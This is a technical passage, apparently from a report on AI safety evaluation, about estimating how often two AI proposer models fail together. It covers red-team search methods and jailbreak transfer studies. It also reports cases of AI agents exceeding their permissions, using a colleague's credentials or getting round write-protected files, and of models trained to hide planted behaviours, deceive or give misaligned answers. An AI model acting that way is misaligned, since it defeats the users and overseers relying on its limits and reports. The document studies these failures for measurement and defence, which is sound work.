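
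Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For three categories, the best version of the method estimated failure probabilities of 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31%, against reference values of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. These failures are common enough to measure by counting, so the test shows that the method runs on a modern model, but not how accurate it would be for a failure with a probability of one in a million.

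Another of their experiments is relevant to failures that testers recognise only after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the failure almost seven times as probable, and reused the old samples. The versions of weighted ensemble that used activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference value. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original, narrower failure gave estimates about 60% too low. Developers who keep weighted samples from the unaltered model could therefore rescore them when an incident reveals a new type of failure. The new estimate will be precise only if enough of the samples show that failure.

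### From one proposer to two

These four papers each estimate failure rates for only one model at a time, but testers can use the same methods to estimate E[θ_A θ_B], the joint failure rate of two models in Littlewood and Miller's theory. If the proposers work separately, a tester can estimate each one's failure probability on each task, multiply the two, and average the products over the tasks.

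Suppose both proposers fail with probability one in a million on 99.9% of tasks and one in 100 on the rest:

| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Failure probability of each proposer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability that both fail | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Multiplying the overall failure rates would give the tester a joint rate of about 1.2 in 10 billion. The true rate is about 800 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the hard tasks.

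The tester can estimate how often both proposers fail together without ever seeing it happen. On one hard task, each proposer will fail about ten times in 1,000 runs, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. If the tester instead paired the runs and counted joint failures, the expected count would be 0.1.

Calculating the joint failure rate of two copies of one model still requires two separate estimates of the model's failure rate. Squaring a single estimate gives too high a result on average, because the mean of a noisy estimate's square is higher than the square of its mean. If the estimates varied as much as those from the best weighted-ensemble version in Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, squaring would overstate the joint rate by a factor of about 3.4.

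Choosing the tasks is harder than measuring them. A tester who samples 100 tasks at random has a 90% chance of getting no hard ones, and would then estimate a joint rate 100,000 times too low, however precisely they measured each task. The tester needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one hard one. Running each proposer 300 times on each task would take 1.8 million runs in total and would reveal most of the hard tasks in the sample, which the tester could then measure with fresh runs. Waiting for a joint failure would take about 30 million runs of each proposer. The estimate would still be rough, because only about three of the 3,000 tasks would be hard.

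Very small failure probabilities on single tasks matter less for a pair of proposers than for one. If each proposer fails on a task less than once in 10,000 runs, all such tasks together can add at most one in 100 million to the joint failure rate, no matter how many there are. A tester who wants to show a joint rate below one in 10 million should therefore spend most of their effort finding tasks where both proposers fail noticeably often, rather than distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion on ordinary tasks.

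Jones and colleagues forecast that upper end of the difficulty function for one model at a time. Separate forecasts for two proposers would show how bad each one's worst tasks are likely to be, but not whether both proposers have the same worst tasks.

If the proposers always give the same answer to a task, as in Wu and Hilton's setting, the joint failure rate is simply the share of tasks on which both fail. Splitting could estimate it directly with a joint score, the lower of the two proposers' scores:

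s(x) = min[s_A(x), s_B(x)].

This score reaches the threshold only when both proposers fail. But Parulekar and Liu's version of splitting would not work here, because it varies the activations of one model. Artificial activations in proposer A may not correspond to any real input, so there may be no input to give to proposer B. The tester would have to vary actual tasks instead, and the two methods that searched real inputs were the ones that often returned estimates of zero.

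### Conditions on the estimate

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if "the task" includes everything that the proposers share. Suppose both use the same search tool, which returns a misleading page in 1% of runs on some task, and each proposer fails whenever it gets that page. Each fails in 1% of runs when tested separately, so the product is 0.01%. But if both receive the same search results in deployment, they fail together in 1% of runs. The tester should record the search results as part of the task and average over them as well.

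The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise the failure. Liu and colleagues used automatic classifiers, so they estimated the probability that the classifier flags an output. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times higher. People can correct this by reviewing the few flagged outputs, but that will not reveal the failures that the classifier missed, which are as much of a problem here as in ordinary testing.

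The mix of tasks has to match real use. In the example with hard and ordinary tasks, if hard tasks made up 1% of real work instead of 0.1%, the joint failure rate would be ten times higher. Parulekar and Liu used strings of independently drawn tokens as inputs. This let them calculate precisely, but such strings do not resemble any work people give to a model.

Limited access to the models can also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues' method requires training an altered copy of the model, and the best version of Liu and colleagues' method requires reading the model's activations. A designer who uses a company's model over the internet can usually do neither. Dorman and colleagues' basic method needs only the finished outputs. But when Yang and colleagues ran it on their own rarer events, it recorded no failures for those with probabilities below about one in 100,000, even though it used more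 computing than their method.

The most serious risk is that the samples miss an entire way of failing, as with the database console. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the sampled outputs have similar weights, because the missing outputs are the ones that would have had large weights. The risk is greater for a joint estimate if the tester uses the same surrogate and classifier for both proposers, since both estimates are then likely to omit the same failures. If each estimate captures only half of the true probability on every task, the estimated joint rate is a quarter of the true rate.

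A failure found by other means, such as red teaming, is a partial check on the estimate. A successful attack does not show how often the failure happens, but a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate p(y)/q(y) for the failing output. If that weight is far larger than those in the sample, the altered model still rarely produces that kind of failure, and the estimate is probably too low.

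## Red-teaming and adversarial search for shared failures

Methods for estimating the probability of a rare failure start from a description of that failure. A *red team*, a group of people or programs that looks for inputs on which a model goes wrong, can find a type of failure that no one has observed before and then describe it. But a red team picks tasks that seem likely to cause failure, so the share of its tasks on which two proposers both fail is not an estimate of how often they fail together in use.

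Red teams can look for shared failures in three ways:

| Design | What it yields | How the search biases it |
|---|---|---|
| Search against proposer A, then replay the findings on B | The share of the failures found on A that also defeat B | Too low if the search exploits quirks of A, too high if it favours tasks that are hard for every model |
| Search for tasks that defeat all proposers at once | Examples of shared failures | Finds examples even for proposers that hardly ever fail together in use |
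| Give separate teams the same proposers and compare their findings | An estimate of how many shared failure types both teams missed | Too low if both teams find the easy types |

### Replaying one proposer's failures on another

Suppose a red team finds 200 tasks on which proposer A fails, and proposer B fails on 120 of them. The overlap is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. These figures describe the failures that this search finds, not those that users will encounter.

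The overlap between A's and B's failures can differ widely between red-team results and ordinary use. Perhaps A sometimes ignores a limit stated in a long document, as B does, and sometimes misreads a table, which B never does. If the red team found 120 failures of the first kind and 80 of the second, B shares 60% of the failures found in A. But if misread tables cause 95% of A's failures in ordinary use, the overlap there is 5%. A tester can correct for this by weighting each kind of failure by its frequency in use, but for rare failures that frequency is usually unknown.

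The red team should also compare the 60% with B's failure rate on everything it tried, which means running B on the tasks that A handled correctly too. If that overall rate is 55%, A's failures barely predict B's within that set. The red team should also repeat the search starting from B, because a weak proposer may fail on nearly every task that a strong one fails, while the strong one handles most of the tasks that the weak one fails.

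If B fails on none of 50 failures found on A, the 95% upper bound on the overlap is about 6%, again for that search only. This assumes the 50 findings are independent. If they are variations on five tricks, and all variations of a trick succeed or fail together, the red team has run only five trials and the bound rises to 45%. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, and that a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

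Random variation in models' answers can make their failures seem to overlap less than they do. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models on 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Each model answered every prompt 20 times. Some pairs of models shared a base model, the result of the first and longest stage of training, and differed only in the order of their later training examples. Other pairs had base models trained separately, on either the same data or different data.

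| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Reliable failures that carry over | Second model's failure rate on the first one's worst prompts, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Training data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A "reliable failure" is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. Pairs of models with the same base model had almost identical weaknesses, yet a quarter of one model's reliable failures did not count as reliable on the other, because a small change in the failure rate can move a prompt across the threshold. So a tester who finds failures on model A and sees 60% of them carry over to another model can't conclude that the other 40% are unique to A. Rerunning those prompts on A would show how many fail again.

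The last column avoids this problem. Chang and colleagues used half of the first model's answers to pick the 10% of prompts on which it failed most often, then measured its failure rate on those prompts using the other half. By this measure, even models trained on different data shared most of their worst weaknesses.

Testing a second model with only the attack that worked best on the first can also be misleading. Among pairs of models with the same base model, the same template out of 91 was the most effective attack on both models in 67% of cases, but this fell to 27% for pairs that shared only their training data. The second model may have an equally serious weakness to a different template.

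These models had at most a billion parameters, and nearly all had the same safety training. The automatic judge also missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit with human labels corrected to 28%. The percentages may not apply to larger models, but measuring a proposer's agreement with itself is still necessary for them.

### Transfer between developers' models

Early transfer tests gave very different results for different target models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found attacks on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. A designer pairing one of the open models with a second proposer could have inferred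 that their failures overlapped heavily if the second was an OpenAI model, or hardly at all if it was Claude.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 models that take both images and text. An attack image made for one model always defeated that model but had little or no effect on the others, even those built from the same language model, unless they were near-copies. When models differed only in some additional training data, the attack raised their score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made for.

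Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that such attacks might still exist. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported image attacks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to searches that fitted their images too closely to the model under attack. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat the 2024 result as evidence that these models had separate weaknesses, because the result came from a limit of the search.

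Recent results on text are mixed too. An automated attacker in *David vs. Goliath* (2026) succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which it had trained on, but succeeded far less often on model families with more cautious safety training. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models in 380 pairings. Attacks transferred more between models with similar internal representations, and no very similar pair had low transfer. Strong attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs, so high similarity is better evidence of transfer than low similarity is of its absence.

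*Manifold of Failure* (2026) searched five models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral for failures and recorded them on a common grid of 625 cells, each covering one kind of prompt. It measured the overlap between each pair of models by the Jaccard index, the number of cells where both models failed divided by the number where at least one did. The highest value, 0.69, was between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The three Anthropic models scored only 0.48 to 0.55 with one another.

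If two models fail on equally many cells, those values mean that the second fails on between 65% and 82% of the cells where the first fails. All five models failed on 28 cells, but this count may be unreliable because the published cell counts add up to 489 instead of 625. Overlap between cells is also higher than overlap between tasks, because two models can fail in the same cell on different prompts.

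Almost all of this evidence concerns jailbreaks, where somebody tries to make the model misbehave. It shows that models from different developers can share weaknesses, but it does not measure how often two proposers would leave the same precaution out of a plan.

### Running one audit on several models

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, came closer to ordinary work. They tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro for *overeagerness*, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for or allowed. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor model continue it by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations:

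| Situation | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 sessions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's own credentials stop working | Using a colleague's credentials | 1 to 6 |
| A file is write-protected | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 |

Each model had the highest failure rate in a different situation. But on the write-protected file, one model failed in 94 of 100 sessions and the others in at least 87 each, so all three must have failed together in at least 68.

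An agent might reasonably mistake a read-only file for a broken setting, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. Kimi K3 still failed in 13 sessions, while the other two models never did. The rule reduced the all-fail count from at least 68 to zero, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on the all-fail rate for sessions of this kind. Overlap evidently depends on the instructions as well as the models, so a tester has to measure it under the instructions the proposers will have in use.

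The colleague's credentials test can't support a similar conclusion. Each model failed at most six times, so if the models failed independently, any pair would be expected to fail together less than once in 100 sessions. In several sessions the agent never came across the credentials, so it had no chance to misuse them. One auditor model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran and judged all the sessions, so any situation it failed to create was missing from the tests of all three models.

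An audit of many models can reveal little about overlap in their failures if it stops at the first success on each model. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an automated red team got 300 models to reveal a secret from their instructions, but recorded only the first technique that worked on each. Many successes involved French, but the red team had tried French before other languages. The result shows that this type of failure is widespread, but measuring overlap would require running every successful prompt on every model.

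### Searching for tasks that defeat every proposer

A *joint search* looks directly for inputs on which every model fails. Schaeffer and colleagues made one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image defeated all eight models in its group, and finding it took about as many steps as defeating a single model. None of the images worked on any model outside its group.

A joint search can find a shared failure even when failures found in one model rarely transfer to the others, because it can choose from an enormous number of inputs and needs only one that makes every model fail. Independent proposers have shared failures too. If two proposers each fail independently on one task in 1,000, they will fail together on about ten tasks in 10 million. An efficient search might find one of those ten, but that would not be evidence against independence.

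The joint search gives the tester an example of a shared failure. The tester can check whether the evaluator would reject the flawed plans. They can also write realistic variations of the task and count how many make every proposer fail. If 40 of 100 do, the search has probably found part of a common shock, and the next step is to estimate how often such tasks come up. If none do, the example may depend on an odd detail that no user would supply.

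A designer who can't run a joint search on a company's closed model might use open models as stand-ins. The experiments on images suggest that this works only if the stand-ins are near-copies of the target. Attacks found on a group of eight models very similar to the target usually transferred to it almost fully.

### Comparing the findings of separate teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. This method, *capture-recapture*, also works on lists of failure types. Suppose one team finds 30 failure types that all the proposers share, another finds 20, and 12 types are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all types, its 20 are 40% of the total:

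N = n₁n₂/m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types that the two teams found, and m is the number they both found. The two lists together contain 38 types, which leaves 12 unseen. Chance alone gives the estimate of 50 a standard error of about seven.

The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a type the first team found than one it missed. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about programs applies here too. If some types are easier to find than others, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. For example, there might be 75 types, including 15 easy ones that each team has an 80% chance of finding. For each of the other 60, the first team has a 30% chance and the second a 13% chance. On average, the teams would still find about 30 and 20 types, with about 12 in common, but they would miss about 37 types,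 not the 12 that the method estimates.

In the extreme case, the 12 shared types are so easy that any team would find them. The other 18 types on one list and 8 on the other don't overlap, so the lists then place no upper limit on how many types remain unfound.

Teams that search in different places cause the opposite error, because their lists would have few failure types in common and make the total look too large. *STAR* (2024) compared conversations from several red-teaming efforts. One effort was told to look for gender stereotypes and racial bias, and its findings clustered there. The findings of two others with more open instructions clustered on malicious use and on narrow failures such as the release of personal information. The count also depends on how the teams define a type, since one team may list "exceeds its permissions" once and another may list five versions of it.

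### Estimating the chance of a new type

Capture-recapture estimates how many types are unseen but not how often they occur. Twelve unseen types might together affect one task in 100 or one in a billion. The *Good-Turing estimator*, which came out of Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, estimates their total probability. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating the kinds of behaviour that a program shows as species, and estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. A version in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) counts only the items of interest, which here would be shared failures:

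estimated probability of unseen types = (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of tasks).

If 10,000 random tasks reveal nine types of shared failure, four of them only once, the chance that the next task reveals a tenth type is about 4 in 10,000. This estimate comes from treating each task in turn as if it were the next one. A task shows a failure type absent from the other 9,999 only if that type occurred once, which is true of four of the 10,000 tasks.

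Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answered one question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimated probability of an unseen meaning was 3/15, or 20%. The true probability was 21% in the population they assumed for the example. But if four meanings instead of three had appeared only once in the 15 answers, the estimate would have been 27%.

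Estimating the number of unseen meanings was much harder. The Chao estimator squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. With three meanings seen once and two seen twice, it gives 3²/(2 × 2), or about two unseen meanings, whereas the assumed population had 21. Red teams could similarly underestimate the number of unseen failure types when there are many that are each very rare.

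The Good-Turing estimate can also be falsely reassuring. If no shared failure appears in 10,000 tasks, no type has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate is still 3 in 10,000, and a tester should report that bound instead.

The estimate applies to real use only if the tasks are a random sample of those the proposers will meet. Applied to a red team's attempts, it gives at best the chance that another attempt by the same search will find something new, and even that is doubtful if the team changes its approach after each result. Like the 3/n bound, it also fails when future conditions differ from those sampled. If the proposers later get a payment tool that 5% of tasks require, and they all fail in a new way on a tenth of those tasks, the new type of failure has a probability of 5 in 1,000, more than ten times the estimate of 4 in 10,000.

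It is uncertain how quickly red teams run out of new failure types. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that within one field of use, the number of known failure types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If growth were exactly logarithmic and going from 100 to 1,000 failures revealed ten new types, going from 1,000 to 10,000 would reveal ten more, so new types would become rarer but never run out. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured this curve. A red team with a complete log could do so by counting the types in random subsets of its findings.

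### What a failed search is worth

Finding a shared failure is usually much stronger evidence than finding none. If two proposers each fail on one in 1,000 tasks, one joint failure in 520 random tasks multiplies the odds that their failures overlap completely, rather than occur independently, by about 600, while no joint failures divides those odds by only 1.7.

This difference depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, using 520 prompts. If the higher rate is one in 100,000, a single failure nearly doubles the odds in favour of that rate, while a clean result changes them by less than 1%. If the higher rate is one in 100, a clean result is the stronger evidence and shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single failure favours the lower rate in this case, because the higher rate would produce about five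 failures on average.

A single shared failure refutes the claim that the proposers never fail together. Whether it is also evidence against statistical independence depends on how the red team found it. If B fails on one task in 1,000, and no more often on tasks that A fails, then replaying 50 of A's failures on B has about a 5% chance of producing one shared failure and about a 0.1% chance of producing two. Two shared failures would therefore be strong evidence against independence, provided that the replayed tasks resemble real ones. Shared failures found by a joint search that can defeat almost any set of proposers are not such evidence, because the search would succeed whether or not the proposers were independent.

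For a failed search, what matters is its *power*, the probability that it finds a shared failure if there is one. Let q₁ be that probability, and let q₀ be the probability that the search reports a shared failure when there is none of the kind that matters. Kaur shows that a clean result multiplies the odds that there is such a failure by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean search divides the odds by nine. If both are 0.9, a clean search leaves the odds unchanged, so a red team's success rate alone is not enough to judge its clean results.

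Testers can measure q₁ by planting faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for single models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

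The last column below starts from a 50% chance that a fault is present and shows what remains after a search of that power finds nothing, assuming no false alarms:

| Search | Runs that found the planted behaviour | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% | 39% |
| Conversation with the most effective tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 44% |

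Repeating a search helps less than these averages suggest. Ten runs would find almost 99% of behaviours if each had a 35.5% chance of being found per run. But in one version of the model, using only conversation, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in just one of 16 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 48% chance of finding it. With either of two other tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs. Running several different searches is therefore a better test than repeating one many times.

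For shared failures, the tester would plant the same fault in copies of A and B, so that both fail on the same small class of tasks. They would mix these pairs with unaltered ones and give them all to a red team that doesn't know which are which. The share of altered pairs in which the team finds the planted fault estimates q₁. Its reports on the unaltered pairs help estimate q₀, though some of them may be real shared failures that the tester did not know about. The tester needs a fairly large number of pairs, because a red team that finds all of 20 planted faults could still have a power as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

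Planted faults can also be used in a capture-recapture estimate of how many types of shared failure exist. If a red team finds 8 of 20 planted faults and 12 natural types of shared failure, its catch rate is 40%, which suggests about 30 natural types in all.

The tester has to confirm that the planted faults are present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models against an unaltered Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass. A search that finds five faults among 13 such models appears to have 38% power, but its power is 71% if only seven of the faults exist.

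Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make a search look more powerful than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that this kind of narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas natural faults may be more diffuse. Planted faults are also limited to types that someone thought of. If one group invents the faults and another searches without seeing the list, the exercise at least tests whether the red team can find failures it did not imagine itself.

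## Arguments from how the proposers were built

Benchmarks and red teams provide evidence only about failures that somebody has provoked, but facts about how developers built two proposers are available before either one fails. If both models learned database administration from the same manuals, and the manuals never mention a certain precaution, both will probably leave it out of their plans, even if no test has checked for it. A list of the causes that two proposers share can therefore help in judging types of failure that nobody has seen.

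The inference has two steps. A cause has to affect both proposers, and it has to make them fail on the same tasks. Such a cause raises the covariance between their difficulty functions, and with it the joint failure rate. Designers often know something about the first step, but the second is an empirical question that researchers have tested for only a few causes.

### An inventory of shared causes

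| Shared cause | How it could make both proposers fail |
|---|---|
| Training data | The texts that both learned from omit or misstate a precaution |
| Base model | Both inherit the gaps and habits of one pretrained model |
| Common teacher | Both learned from a third model's answers, including its mistakes |
| Training method and reward | Raters or grading programs favoured plans that only looked complete |
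| Specification | The description of the task leaves out a requirement |
| Prompt | Both receive the same misleading instruction |
| Tools and evidence source | Both read the same wrong page or rely on the same faulty tool |

The designer of a proposer-evaluator system controls the last three causes, and the models' developers control the first four.

Experiments on conventional software suggest that testing removes specification faults less effectively than other faults. Bishop describes a German experiment on reactor shutdown programs in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults. One likely reason is that testers who work from a specification do not test for what it leaves out. An evaluator that checks proposals against the task description the proposers were given has the same weakness.

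### Traits from a common teacher

In *distillation*, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student can copy the teacher's visible mistakes and can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the second effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

In the subliminal learning procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every continuation that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often "cat". Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher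 if both started from the same initial parameters. They found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

Later experiments mostly confirm that the base model matters a great deal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models learned from the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

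An ability can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after learning from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the shared causes one at a time. They used Pythia models, which are small, open and all trained on the same text, and compared each student with controls whose teacher had no special preference. The last row adds pairs that match a Pythia model with an OLMo model, which has a different architecture.

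| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

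Transfer was far weaker on average without a common base model, but no single shared property was necessary for it. Some transfer was strong even when the models shared neither property, with a largest gain of 61 points. However, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Transfer between different models was much more reliable when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students built on the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use this kind of training in the later stages of building a model. It requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, so proposers from one developer are more likely to share such a teacher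 than proposers from rival companies.

To see what these results could mean for overlap, suppose that the trait is a failure, equally likely on every task, and that two proposers learned from the same teacher. If both have the teacher's base model and each shows the failure on 60% of tasks, they fail together on 36%. If the second has a different base model and shows the failure on only 3% of tasks, they fail together on 1.8%. The proposers share a teacher in both cases, but their joint failure rate is 20 times as high when they also share its base model.

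A shared trait may also stay hidden until a particular prompt reveals it. Nief and colleagues trained a student model under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The training data were numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At one setting, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues dispute that it depends on LoRA, because they also found transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's parameters.

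Nearly all these traits are harmless preferences, and the experiments compare a teacher with a student, not two students of one teacher. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour can spread through distillation.

### The same training fault in different models

Developers who never exchange models or data can still make the same training mistake, and its effects can spread well beyond the task being trained. In a 2025 study of *emergent misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers called for the eradication of humanity.

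The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the experimenters selected for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions they registered in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, using only scores from a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A faulty reward can therefore cause the effect without any bad examples to imitate. One internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was more active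 in every misaligned model they examined. That suggests a common mechanism, but all the models came from one developer.

Other developers' models often do not react this way. Schreiber and Goldstein gave twelve open models the same training on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), so experiments on small models may understate the risk for the large ones that designers are likely to use as proposers. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided the misalignment while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Two developers who use the same flawed data may therefore get different results because one trains for longer.

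Two models that become misaligned need not fail on the same tasks. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could show very different mixes of the eight kinds.

The training data help predict where the failures will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took models that had not yet been trained on harmful examples and measured how close each of 822 prompts was to those examples in the model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after the training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts by distance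 and compared the groups' averages, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate.

If two proposers learned from the same flawed data and represent tasks similarly, the findings of Li and colleagues imply that both will fail most often near those data. Different flawed data may have different effects. In one OLMo model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice caused similar internal changes (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), while the changes caused by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The fact that two models both had harmful training is therefore a weaker argument for overlap if the training differed.

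### The shared-cause fraction

Engineers at nuclear power stations face a similar problem with equipment. A station may have two emergency pumps that each fail rarely, but one wrong maintenance procedure can disable both. The *shared-cause fraction*, which the engineers call the beta factor, is the share of one pump's failures whose cause also makes the other fail. For two components with the same failure rate,

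joint failure rate ≥ shared-cause fraction × failure rate.

If two AI proposers each fail once in 1,000 tasks, and 5% of those failures have a shared cause that makes both fail, they fail together on at least 5 tasks in 100,000. That is 50 times the rate for independent proposers. This is a minimum because failures with separate causes sometimes also coincide.

The fraction has a large effect when failures are rare. If each proposer fails once in a million tasks and the fraction is still 5%, the dependence ratio is at least 50,000. With the fraction unchanged, making both proposers ten times as reliable makes their joint failures only about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times if the proposers were independent. But the fraction may not stay the same as models improve. A Gaussian copula fitted to common errors implies that the shared portion shrinks as failures become rarer.

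Engineers estimate the fraction from records of past failures. Suppose records from many stations with paired pumps contain 190 failures of one pump alone and five events in which a single cause disabled both. That makes 200 pump failures, ten of them from shared causes, so the fraction is 5%. With only five shared events, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

For a new design without records of its own, engineers can use a checklist. They check, for example, whether the two channels are physically separate, whether they use different technology and whether different people maintain them. They score each answer and use a table to convert the total into a fraction. The conversion is based on experience with earlier equipment and on judgement.

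AI developers have no comparable records. To make an estimate, they would need to count the failures that affected only one model and those that affected several, and identify the cause of each. Investigators can open a pump and find a worn bearing, but they can rarely trace a bad plan to a particular training text. Stations also run the same type of pump for decades, while developers replace their models within months. A checklist for AI proposers could list the causes in the inventory above, but nobody has the data to convert its score into a percentage.

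Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (November 2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the fraction to language models by assuming values from 0 to 1 and comparing the results. Each of three models read European Chemicals Agency web pages and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times per substance. A program then took a majority vote on each statement. On the seven substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70.

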